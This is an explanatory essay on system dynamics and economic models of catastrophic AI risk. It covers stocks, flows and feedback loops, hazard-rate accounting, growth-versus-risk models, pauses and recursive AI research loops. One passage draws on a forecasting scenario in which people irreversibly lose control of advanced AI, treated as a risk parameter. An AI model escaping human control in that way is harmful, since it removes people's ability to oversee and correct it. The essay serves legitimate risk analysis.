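# Feedback loops, stocks and flows in models of catastrophic AI risk

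## Stocks, flows and feedback loops

Models of catastrophic AI risk try to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a very large disaster, up to human extinction, and how that likelihood changes over the years. The simplest assume a fixed chance per year or extend a past trend. Others track quantities that build up or run down, such as computer chips, AI systems in use or public trust, and how a change in one of these can lead to further changes in the same quantity. For example, more chips allow better AI, better AI earns more money, and the money buys more chips. A serious accident might have the opposite effect if it leads to regulation that slows the next release.

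The tools for this kind of model come from system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that they could produce the swings even if the wider economy was steady. His book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) set out the method, and by 1970 he was applying it to the world's population, industry and resources. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the best-known study of that kind, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), later wrote an introduction for general readers, *Thinking in Systems* (2009). John Sterman, also at MIT, wrote a large textbook, *Business Dynamics* (2000). By 2026, applications of system dynamics included a model for pausing AI.

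### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and can be measured at a single moment, such as the water in a tub, the money in an account or the number of chips installed in data centres. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as litres per minute through a tap, dollars of wages per month or chips bought per year. Because their units differ by "per unit of time", it makes no sense to add a stock to a flow or to ask which is larger, but dividing a stock by a flow gives a time. For example, a tap that delivers 20 litres per minute fills an empty 300-litre tub in 15 minutes.

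If the units don't make clear whether a quantity is a stock or a flow, imagining that time has stopped usually does. Whatever would still exist is a stock. A bathtub would still hold water of a measurable depth, though none would be flowing in or out. The test also works for things without a physical form. A company would still have its debts and its reputation, but it would have no revenue, because revenue exists only over an interval.

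One equation connects the two:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t$$

The stock now, $S_t$, equals the stock one period earlier, plus the inflow during the period, $I_t$, minus the outflow, $O_t$. Both flows are amounts, each a rate multiplied by the length of the period, so every term is in the same unit, such as litres, chips or dollars. MIT's *Road Maps 4* (1993), a self-study guide that Forrester supervised, makes it a principle of the field that all terms in an equation must have the same dimensions. If the periods shrink towards zero, the rule becomes $dS/dt = I - O$, where $I$ and $O$ are now rates, and the stock at any time is its starting value plus the integral of $I - O$.

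Suppose a bathtub has 50 litres of water in it and drains at a steady 10 litres per minute. The tap adds 20 litres in the first minute and 2 litres less each minute after that.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Net flow (litres) | Water at end of minute (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | +8 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | +6 | 74 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | +4 | 78 |
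| 5 | 12 | 10 | +2 | 80 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 78 |

The inflow falls from the second minute on, but the water keeps rising until the end of the fifth because more is still coming in than going out. By the time the level starts to drop, the tap is running at less than half its initial rate. Turning the tap down early changes how fast the tub fills and how high the water gets. For the level to drop, the inflow must fall below the outflow.

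Stocks also create delays between causes and effects. A warehouse lets a factory produce more than it sells for months before anybody has to act. Sterman emphasizes this role, arguing that stocks give systems inertia and memory, and that systems are often out of equilibrium because stocks allow inflow and outflow to differ.

### How people misjudge accumulation

Educated adults often fail to apply this simple rule. In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. Fewer than half drew the right curve, even though the patterns were simple. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman then ran a series of experiments to find out why, described in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008).

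Their basic task uses a graph with two lines, which show how many people enter and leave a department store each minute over half an hour. Participants say when the most people entered, when the most left, when the most were in the store and when the fewest were. The last two questions need no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until the lines cross at minute 13, so the store is fullest then. The area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it, so the store is emptiest at the end.

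The first participants were 173 students in a graduate course at MIT. All had taken calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all read the graph correctly (96 and 95 per cent on the two questions about flows). Only 44 per cent found the moment when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent the moment when it was emptiest. The most common mistake about the peak, made by 29 per cent, was to put it at minute 8, when arrivals most exceeded departures. Another 17 per cent thought it was impossible to tell from the graph.

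Cronin and colleagues then tested whether participants did poorly because they had too much data, were bad at reading graphs, found the setting unfamiliar, or did not care.

| Version of the task | Participants | Right about the fullest moment | Right about the emptiest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph, 30 minutes | 173, MIT course | 44% | 31% |
| Only 12 minutes of data, as a line graph, bar graph, table or text | 264, MIT course | 56% | 46% |
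| Same graph, told as a store, a bathtub or two cars | 47, Carnegie Mellon | 28% | 26% |
| Free to leave once every answer was right (first attempt) | 32, George Mason | 16% | 13% |
| Warm-up exercise in counting the people in the store | 37, George Mason | 27% | 38% |

The rows come from different universities, so comparisons between them mean little. Within each experiment, the changes helped only somewhat or not at all. Tables and text did no better than graphs. Participants who wanted to leave, and were told after each attempt which answers were wrong, needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both stock questions right, and a few still hadn't when the hour was up. Some of the groups were very small (13 people had the bathtub story), so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit, but they are very unlikely to have missed a change that eliminated the errors.

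The warm-up exercise is the most telling of these. Each minute, ten people enter an initially empty store and five leave, and participants write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen of the 37 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote the net flow, 5, every time.

In a last experiment, 282 MIT students drew the curve of the stock themselves, and 54 per cent drew the right shape. The share was 83 per cent when the flows were constant but only 19 per cent when the inflow followed an S-curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent matched the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock should look like the flow that feeds it. They point to the national debt, which keeps rising when the yearly deficit falls, and to greenhouse gases, whose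 concentration rises as long as emissions exceed what natural processes remove.

The heuristic gives the right answer in one case. If the net flow grows exponentially, the stock it feeds does too, and the two curves have the same shape. So while purchases of AI chips grow at a steady percentage, mistaking the curve of purchases for the curve of installed chips does no harm. The mistake starts to matter when purchases level off or fall, which is when people will be asking whether the danger has passed.

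It is less clear how much training helps. Nearly a decade after those experiments, Gonzalez (2017) still described the failure as robust and hard to overcome, though she based that judgement on the same experiments. In his lecture *All Models Are Wrong*, Sterman admitted that he fell far short of his goals in teaching students to think this way.

### Feedback loops and delays

In the bathtub example, the person at the tap ignored the water level, but in most systems of interest the level of a stock affects its own flows. This creates a feedback loop, a closed chain of causes. The type of loop depends on what happens when the stock is slightly higher than it would otherwise have been. If the consequences raise the net flow into the stock, the loop amplifies the change and is called a reinforcing loop; if they lower it, the loop counteracts the change and is called a balancing loop. Neither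 term implies that the loop is desirable; a bank run, for example, is a reinforcing loop.

The simplest reinforcing loop has a net inflow proportional to the stock, $dS/dt = gS$, and produces exponential growth. A stock of 100 that grows by 10 per cent a year reaches 161 after five years. A model that leaves out the loop and adds a flat 10 a year gives 150, a difference too small to detect in most real data. After twenty years the figures are 673 and 300.

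A tub with a leak that loses 10 per cent of its water each minute is an example of a balancing loop. With a steady inflow of 20 litres per minute, the water settles at 200 litres, where the leak also drains 20 litres per minute. If the inflow rises to 30, the water settles at 300 litres. MIT gives the general rule for simple reinforcing and balancing loops that a constant extra flow changes the system's equilibrium level but not its pattern of behaviour.

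A delay is the time between a cause and its effect within a loop. It can make a balancing loop swing around its target instead of approaching it smoothly. Suppose a plant has 60 workers and wants 100, and each month its managers hire or lay off enough people to close half the gap. With up-to-date figures, the workforce goes from 60 to 80, 90 and 95, and gradually approaches 100. If the managers use headcounts that are two months old, the workforce passes 100 after two months and reaches 130 after four, because they are still correcting a shortage that no longer exists. They then lay people off for too long, and the workforce falls to about 78 in month ten before rising again. The delay alone causes these swings, since the managers have the same target and still correct half the gap they see. A model without the delay would miss both the overshoot and the slump. The General Electric plants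 had a similar problem.

### Two kinds of diagram

Modellers draw these structures in two ways. The first, the causal loop diagram, consists of words joined by arrows, each with a sign. Ford's (2019) glossary of the field defines a link as positive if the second variable moves in the same direction as the first, and negative if it moves in the opposite direction. Some authors write S and O, for "same" and "opposite", instead of plus and minus. A loop with an even number of negative links (or none) is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. These diagrams are quick to draw and easy to show to people who dislike equations.

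Causal loop diagrams also hide the difference between a stock and a flow. George Richardson, a system dynamics scholar at the University at Albany, made this objection in a 1976 paper that *System Dynamics Review* published in 1986, and returned to it in 1997 in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*. The 1997 paper uses the example of a disease from which nobody recovers. Sick people infect susceptible people, and an arrow marked S runs from the infection rate to the number of sick people. Read literally, the arrow means that when the infection rate falls, the number of sick people falls too. This is false, because new infections add to that number even when there are few of them.

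In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 people are sick, and the number of new infections each week equals 0.001 times the number of susceptible people times the number of sick people. New infections rise from about 10 in the first week to about 249 in the seventh, then fall to about 70 in the ninth. The number of sick people rises throughout, from 10 to about 994. The reinforcing loop (more sick people, more infections) dominates at first, and the balancing loop dominates later, as susceptible people run out. This shift is possible because the equation multiplies two stocks, which makes the system nonlinear. Richardson, in a later essay on Forrester's practice, notes that only nonlinear systems can shift from one dominant loop to another in this way.

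The flaw is general, because every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, and therefore at least one arrow from a flow to a stock, where "same direction" and "opposite direction" are wrong. Richardson himself considers the defence that a careful modeller can define the link by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For example, had the infection rate been lower, fewer people would be sick now. This is correct, and he grants that it solves the problem of wording, but he objects that few people are so careful and that the reader still cannot see which quantities accumulate. He prefers boxes around the stocks and plus and minus signs on the arrows, since "plus" can also mean "adds to". The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* later recommended plus and minus for the same reason, although the magazine had previously used S and O.

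A stock-and-flow diagram avoids this problem. Stocks are boxes, flows are pipes with valves that lead into or out of them, and thin arrows show which quantities set each valve. In the disease example, one pipe runs from the box of susceptible people to the box of sick people, so a reader wouldn't mistake a slower flow for a shrinking stock. MIT advises students to build models from these diagrams and to use causal loop diagrams only to explain a finished model. The advice also applies to AI. An arrow from "new AI releases" to "AI systems in use" with only a plus sign can mislead a reader into thinking that the number of systems in use would fall if there were fewer releases next year.

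### AI quantities as stocks and flows

The quantities that matter most in models of AI risk sort into pairs as follows.

| Stock | Unit | What fills it | What drains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | chips | chips bought and installed per year | chips that fail or retire per year |
| AI systems in use | systems | releases per year | withdrawals per year |
| Algorithmic efficiency (results per unit of computation) | index, base year = 1 | improvements per year | little or nothing |
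| Trust | points on a survey scale | gains per year | losses per year |
| Survival probability (the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet) | number from 0 to 1 | nothing | hazard rate × survival probability, per year |

Chips behave just like the water in the tub. If there are 10 million installed, and in one year companies add 6 million and retire 1 million, the total goes to 15 million. Let purchases fall by a third the next year, to 4 million, with the same retirements, and the total still rises, to 18 million. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

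The rows for efficiency and trust are harder to fill with data. Efficiency improves by a percentage more often than by a fixed amount, so its inflow usually depends on the current stock. Trust has no natural unit, so a modeller has to choose a scale before the equation means anything.

The hazard rate in the last row is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Strictly, the flow is this rate multiplied by the remaining survival probability. If the survival probability is 0.90 and the hazard rate is 2 per cent a year, the loss over the next year is about 0.018. The survival probability has no inflow, so a lower hazard rate slows the loss and a rate of zero would stop it, but nothing can reverse it.

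## Risk per year and total risk

If $h$ is the hazard rate, the survival probability $S$ drains according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -h(t)\,S, \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

The solution is

$$S(T) = e^{-H(T)}, \qquad H(T) = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt,$$

where $H$ is cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over time. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for 20 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.20 and a survival probability of $e^{-0.20}$, or 82 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent and not 20, because $S$ shrinks along the way, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

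A limit on the hazard rate can therefore allow a high total risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a regulator might pace AI companies and considers a cap of about 5 per cent a month. If the hazard rate stayed at that cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent.

The chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero only if cumulative risk, the hazard rate summed over time, is finite. At a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the survival probability drops to one half after 69 years and to 37 per cent after a century, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year but halves every 50 years, cumulative risk levels off at about 0.72, which leaves a 49 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A hazard rate that falls only in proportion to $1/t$ doesn't fall fast enough, because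 cumulative risk still grows without limit.

### From years to levels of technology

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner used this accounting to ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The derivation and simulation described here come from the 7 December 2024 version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They released a revision in December 2025.

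In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, $A$. This is state risk. For example, a world with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year that it has them, however quickly or slowly it invented them. If $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress, in levels per year, then crossing a small range of technology $dA$ takes $dA/\dot{A}$ years. Cumulative risk can then be added up over levels of technology instead of years:

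$$\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{h(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA.$$

On the right-hand side, each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard rate at each level, so the total falls, even if more dangerous levels arrive sooner. People living through the acceleration would see the risk per year rise sooner and might wrongly conclude that their chances had worsened.

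The conclusion holds only if cumulative risk is finite. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make cumulative risk finite. In an invented example, the hazard rate is $0.01/A$ per year, where $A$ is the level of technology. Cumulative risk is infinite if $A$ grows as $1+t$, but it is 0.01 if $A$ grows as $(1+t)^2$, which gives a 99 per cent chance of survival.

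### Risk that depends on speed

Danger may also come from introducing new technology rather than from having it. Training a more powerful AI system might be risky because nobody yet knows how it will behave, while keeping an old one running might be fairly safe. This is transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both kinds with one hazard function, which without policy is

$$h = c\,A^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}^{\zeta}.$$

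Here $c$ sets the overall scale and $\alpha$ determines how danger changes with the level of technology. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is an elasticity: a 1 per cent increase in speed raises the hazard rate by about $\zeta$ per cent. Changing variables as before gives

$$H = \int c\,A^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}^{\zeta - 1}\,dA.$$

Doubling the speed multiplies cumulative risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. The 1 is subtracted from the exponent because less time is spent at each level. Acceleration therefore lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1, and has no effect if $\zeta$ is exactly 1.

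To illustrate how much this exponent affects cumulative risk, suppose a dangerous stage of technology lasts 20 years at the present speed, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. The table gives the cumulative risk, with the survival probability in brackets.

| How the hazard rate responds to speed | Half speed (40 years) | Present speed (20 years) | Double speed (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, $\zeta = 0$ (state risk) | 0.40 (67%) | 0.20 (82%) | 0.10 (90%) |
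| In proportion, $\zeta = 1$ | 0.20 (82%) | 0.20 (82%) | 0.20 (82%) |
| With the square, $\zeta = 2$ | 0.10 (90%) | 0.20 (82%) | 0.40 (67%) |

At double speed, the stage lasts ten years in every row, but the hazard rate is 1, 2 or 4 per cent a year, depending on the row. Today's hazard rate is 1 per cent a year in all three rows, so even someone who knew that rate for certain couldn't tell from it whether to speed up or slow down.

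Real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Gan's model of AI has one hazard from operating the current system and another, which Gan calls step hazard, from advancing to a stronger one. Gan credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If each hazard accounted for half of the 1 per cent in the example, and step hazard were proportional to speed, doubling the speed would give ten years at 1.5 per cent a year, for a total of 0.15.

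If the transition part of the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, some intermediate speed is safest. For example, suppose that at the present speed state risk contributes 0.8 percentage points to the hazard rate and transition risk contributes 0.2, and that transition risk rises with the square of speed. Cumulative risk is then lowest, at 0.16, at twice the present speed. At four times the present speed it is 0.20, the same as at the present speed. If the two contributions were swapped, the safest speed would be half the present one.

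The December 2025 revision focuses on this case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in its abstract that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, and that below this rate faster development raises consumption without adding to cumulative risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the condition that the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with experimentation, but that any state risk keeps it above zero. A safest rate above zero rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but it doesn't settle whether AI is now moving too fast. The safest speed is positive in both versions of the example above, and speeding up is safer in only one of them.

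### Models in which speed does not matter

The middle row of the table corresponds to the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *Life and Growth*, a draft of a paper published in 2016, Jones (2010) asked whether a society should keep making discoveries forever if each one has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. He called this a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. In his simplest model, each generation chooses how fast the economy grows, and the death rate is proportional to the growth rate.

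The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, $\gamma$ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of $2^{\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, growth continues forever. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and one choice of death rate, each generation consumes five times as much as the last and accepts a one-in-three chance of dying early. If that chance applies to everyone at once, catastrophe is eventually certain. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, people come to prefer safety, and both growth and the death rate fall to zero. In Jones's richer model, where scientists can work on life-saving ideas, growth slows without stopping.

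Jones (2023) later applied the idea to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagining an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use, so that survival after $T$ years is $e^{-0.01T}$. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Jones puts the current value in the United States at about six times. With $\gamma = 1$, reaching ten takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With $\gamma = 2$, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case. Jones describes the risk figures as made up.

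The years in this model measure how much society uses the AI, and all the growth and risk arrive at once. Even if they were spread out, the speed of growth would not change the total risk, as long as each percentage gain in consumption carried the same danger. If growth were 20 per cent a year and the hazard rate 2 per cent, the 55-fold increase would take 20 years instead of 40, and cumulative risk would still be 0.40. Society would only have to decide how much to use the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that assuming the same danger for each percentage gain amounts to setting $\zeta = 1$ (and $\alpha = -1$).

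In Jones's second AI model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts AI. With $\gamma = 2$, society should accept at most a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction in return for 10 per cent growth, and at most 7.1 per cent even for infinite consumption, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. If the AI also halved ordinary mortality, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent.

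### Stopping, slowing and pausing

Stagnation has opposite effects under the two kinds of risk. Suppose progress stops halfway through the illustrative 20-year stage, when cumulative risk has reached 0.10. Under state risk, the world remains at a dangerous level, which adds 0.01 every year. After ten years of stagnation, cumulative risk reaches 0.20, the same total as finishing the stage, and it keeps rising as long as the stagnation lasts. If the hazard rate is instead proportional to speed, it drops to zero when progress stops. Cumulative risk then stays at 0.10 because nobody attempts the remaining steps.

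If growth slows but doesn't stop, the world still passes through every level of technology, so with $\zeta = 1$ the total risk is the same but comes later. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner can hold both that complete stagnation is the safest path under pure transition risk and that, if there is some growth, faster growth may be safer than slower growth.

Stagnation under state risk is eventually fatal, but that can take a very long time. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to X-Risk and Growth*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that standing still might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the present hazard rate is 0.01 per cent a year, and the alternative is a dangerous transition with a 50 per cent chance of survival and perfect safety afterwards. The chance of surviving 1,000 years of stagnation would be 90 per cent, and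 it would take about 6,900 years to fall to 50 per cent. Someone who cares only about the unlimited future should therefore attempt the transition sooner or later, but someone who cares about the next few centuries should not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant the related point that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy if it never becomes safe.

The effect of a temporary pause depends on what else happens during it. Gan examines this using a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. Half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard and half is step hazard.

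Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. If the company uses a smaller share of its computing power for research, so that the same progress takes 30 months, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with every dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance by 4.7 points. Early models are not very dangerous, so the pause itself adds only about 0.03 to cumulative risk. The company's stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.20. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in operation by then is too dangerous to keep running for the length of a pause.

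The benefit of the early pause depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If the hazard rose more steeply than that, the rapid catch-up could make the pause harmful. People who worry about this call the unused computing power an overhang.

### A risk curve that rises and falls

The calculations so far take the hazard rate at each level of technology as given, and provide no reason to expect it to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If technology allows consumption of $A$, people actually consume a fraction $x$ of it, and the hazard rate is

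$$h = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1,$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant. More technology raises the hazard rate, and sacrificing consumption lowers it. The condition $\beta > \alpha$ means that a society could hold consumption steady, put all further gains into safety, and become safer over time.

When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less and the future is worth more, so at some point the planner begins cutting $x$ and the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after curves in which pollution first rises with economic development and then falls. Survival over unlimited time is possible only if $\gamma$ is above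 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, too slowly for such survival to be possible.

Their simulation starts in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, $\gamma$ is 1.5, and the present hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. Under their formula, with these parameters, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak.

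They then let technology jump ten years ahead, a rise of 22 per cent. The hazard rate immediately goes up from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent a year, but the world skips a decade of risk:

$$\Delta H = -0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx -0.011.$$

The probability of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points from 65 per cent. The gain is modest because the skipped decade contains only a small part of the total risk. A higher estimate of today's hazard rate would give a larger gain.

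The result for transition risk also changes when a planner responds to danger. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$, rather than below 1. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the threshold is 5. The threshold is higher partly because, in this model, the same spending protects against several dangers at once. That is plausible for monitoring waste water for new diseases, which works equally well for one risky experiment or ten, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this part of their paper is not a thorough study of transition risk.

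Very slow growth is also dangerous in the policy model. If technology grows only as a power of time, $t^k$, safety spending may increase too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. With the simulation's values, survival requires $k > 5$.

### Safety that takes calendar time

The above applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Let the hazard rate be $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety policies and tools that improve over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, the hazard rate is $(1+t)^{k-2}$, and cumulative risk is finite if $k$ is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. Speeding up technology by raising $k$ from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes catastrophe certain when survival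 had been possible.

Suppose the hazard rate is multiplied by 0.1. With $k = 0.5$, cumulative risk approaches 0.20, and the probability of survival never falls below 82 per cent. With $k = 1.5$, survival falls to 37 per cent after 35 years and 16 per cent after a century, and eventually approaches zero.

The same thing can happen over a shorter period. Suppose the dangerous stage lies 20 years ahead, and safety work halves the hazard rate every decade whatever the speed of progress. At the present speed, the stage runs from year 20 to year 40, starting at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, and the hazard over the whole stage totals 0.11. At double speed, the stage lasts half as long, but it starts ten years earlier, when safety work has lowered the hazard rate only to 2 per cent, and the total rises to 0.14. If the stage had already begun, doubling the speed would lower the total from 0.11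 to 0.07.

This objection seems to me more serious for AI than for technology in general, because a race to build more capable AI is not a balanced acceleration. Safety capacity is a stock, and building it through laws, treaties and the training of inspectors takes time. But better AI could speed up safety research, which would make the acceleration more balanced.

Gan gives a condition for when a short delay lowers total risk, assuming that development afterwards follows its original path. The benefit of a month's delay is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard, multiplied by the cumulative risk still ahead. This benefit must exceed the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start of the scenario, the benefit is about 0.12 and the hazard about 0.002, so waiting looks very attractive. But the benefit depends on a value for research productivity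 that nobody has measured and that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Waiting for a superintelligent system to become safer prolongs exposure to other dangers, so further delay eventually lowers the chance of survival. The forum post *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* combines a constant background risk with a one-off deployment risk that shrinks over time. If successful deployment ends all further risk, survival is most likely when people wait until the one-off risk has dropped to $r/(r+\lambda)$, where $r$ is the background hazard rate and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the one-off risk falls. Suppose the one-off risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by about 10 per cent a year. With a background hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 30 years and the chance of survival is 96 per cent. With a rate of 1 per cent, the best wait is about 8 years and the chance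 is 84 per cent. Deploying at once gives 80 per cent in both cases.

### Imperfect policy and uncertain hazard functions

The argument that wealth leads to safety also assumes a government that responds to danger roughly as the planner does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future heavily. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI scenarios and growth, lists lack of coordination among the things that could keep the curve from turning down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy need not be perfect. If societies eventually weigh consumption against safety in a reasonable way as they get richer, growth makes that happen sooner. Slowing technology would then reduce total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh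 this benefit.

Some readers have taken the paper as a case against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not go that far. They write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model. They also accept that speed has an ambiguous effect when the danger comes from development itself.

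The hazard function is an assumption. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied risk to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks, according to *Summary*, a forum post about one of his papers. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the hazard rate can also rise with the logarithm of consumption, or level off below an upper limit. The choice of shape can make a large difference to the chance of survival. For example, suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and initially rises by 2 per cent a year. If it keeps growing exponentially, the chance of surviving the next century is 73 per cent. If it follows the logarithm of steadily growing consumption, it rises in a straight line and the chance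 is 82 per cent.

It is hard to choose between such curves from experience. The probability of going twenty years without a catastrophe is 98 per cent if the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and 82 per cent if it is 1 per cent, so a quiet period is only weak evidence for the lower rate. It is even less useful for predicting how the hazard rate would respond to a speed of progress that nobody has yet experienced. The simulation also has technology growing at a steady 2 per cent a year, which leaves out any loop in which better AI raises the growth rate.

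## How AI progress speeds up AI research

AI companies use their AI systems to help research the next ones. Better algorithms make the systems more capable, more capable systems get more research done, and the research leads to better algorithms. A weak loop makes progress somewhat faster, while a strong enough one can make progress accelerate even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

The stock at the centre of the loop is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a result that used to take 100 units of computation now takes 50, efficiency has doubled. The training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also works out how strong the loop must be to sustain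 itself and estimates how strong it is now.

### From Jones's equation to loop strength

They start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas. Applied to AI, it is

$$\dot{A} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the stock of algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the flow of improvements per year, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) is usually at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

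Each exponent is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input when the others stay constant. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, increasing research labour by 1 per cent produces about 0.5 per cent more improvements per year.

The stock also affects its own inflow, with elasticity $1-\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and efficiency doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. Annual improvements rise by a factor of 1.41, but the stock is twice as large, so the percentage growth rate drops to 71 per cent of its earlier value. Percentage growth keeps slowing unless the research staff keeps growing. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research.

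AI adds a second path from the stock to its inflow. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, capability $C$ depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the computation used for training, and capability in turn helps produce improvements. The total elasticity of improvements with respect to efficiency is then

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}.$$

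Each $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the elasticity of the first quantity in its subscript with respect to the second. The first term is the direct effect from Jones's equation, and the second is the strength of the loop through capability, which is the product of the elasticities around the loop. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent increase in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 per cent, the loop strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With a direct elasticity of 0.2, the total is 0.8.

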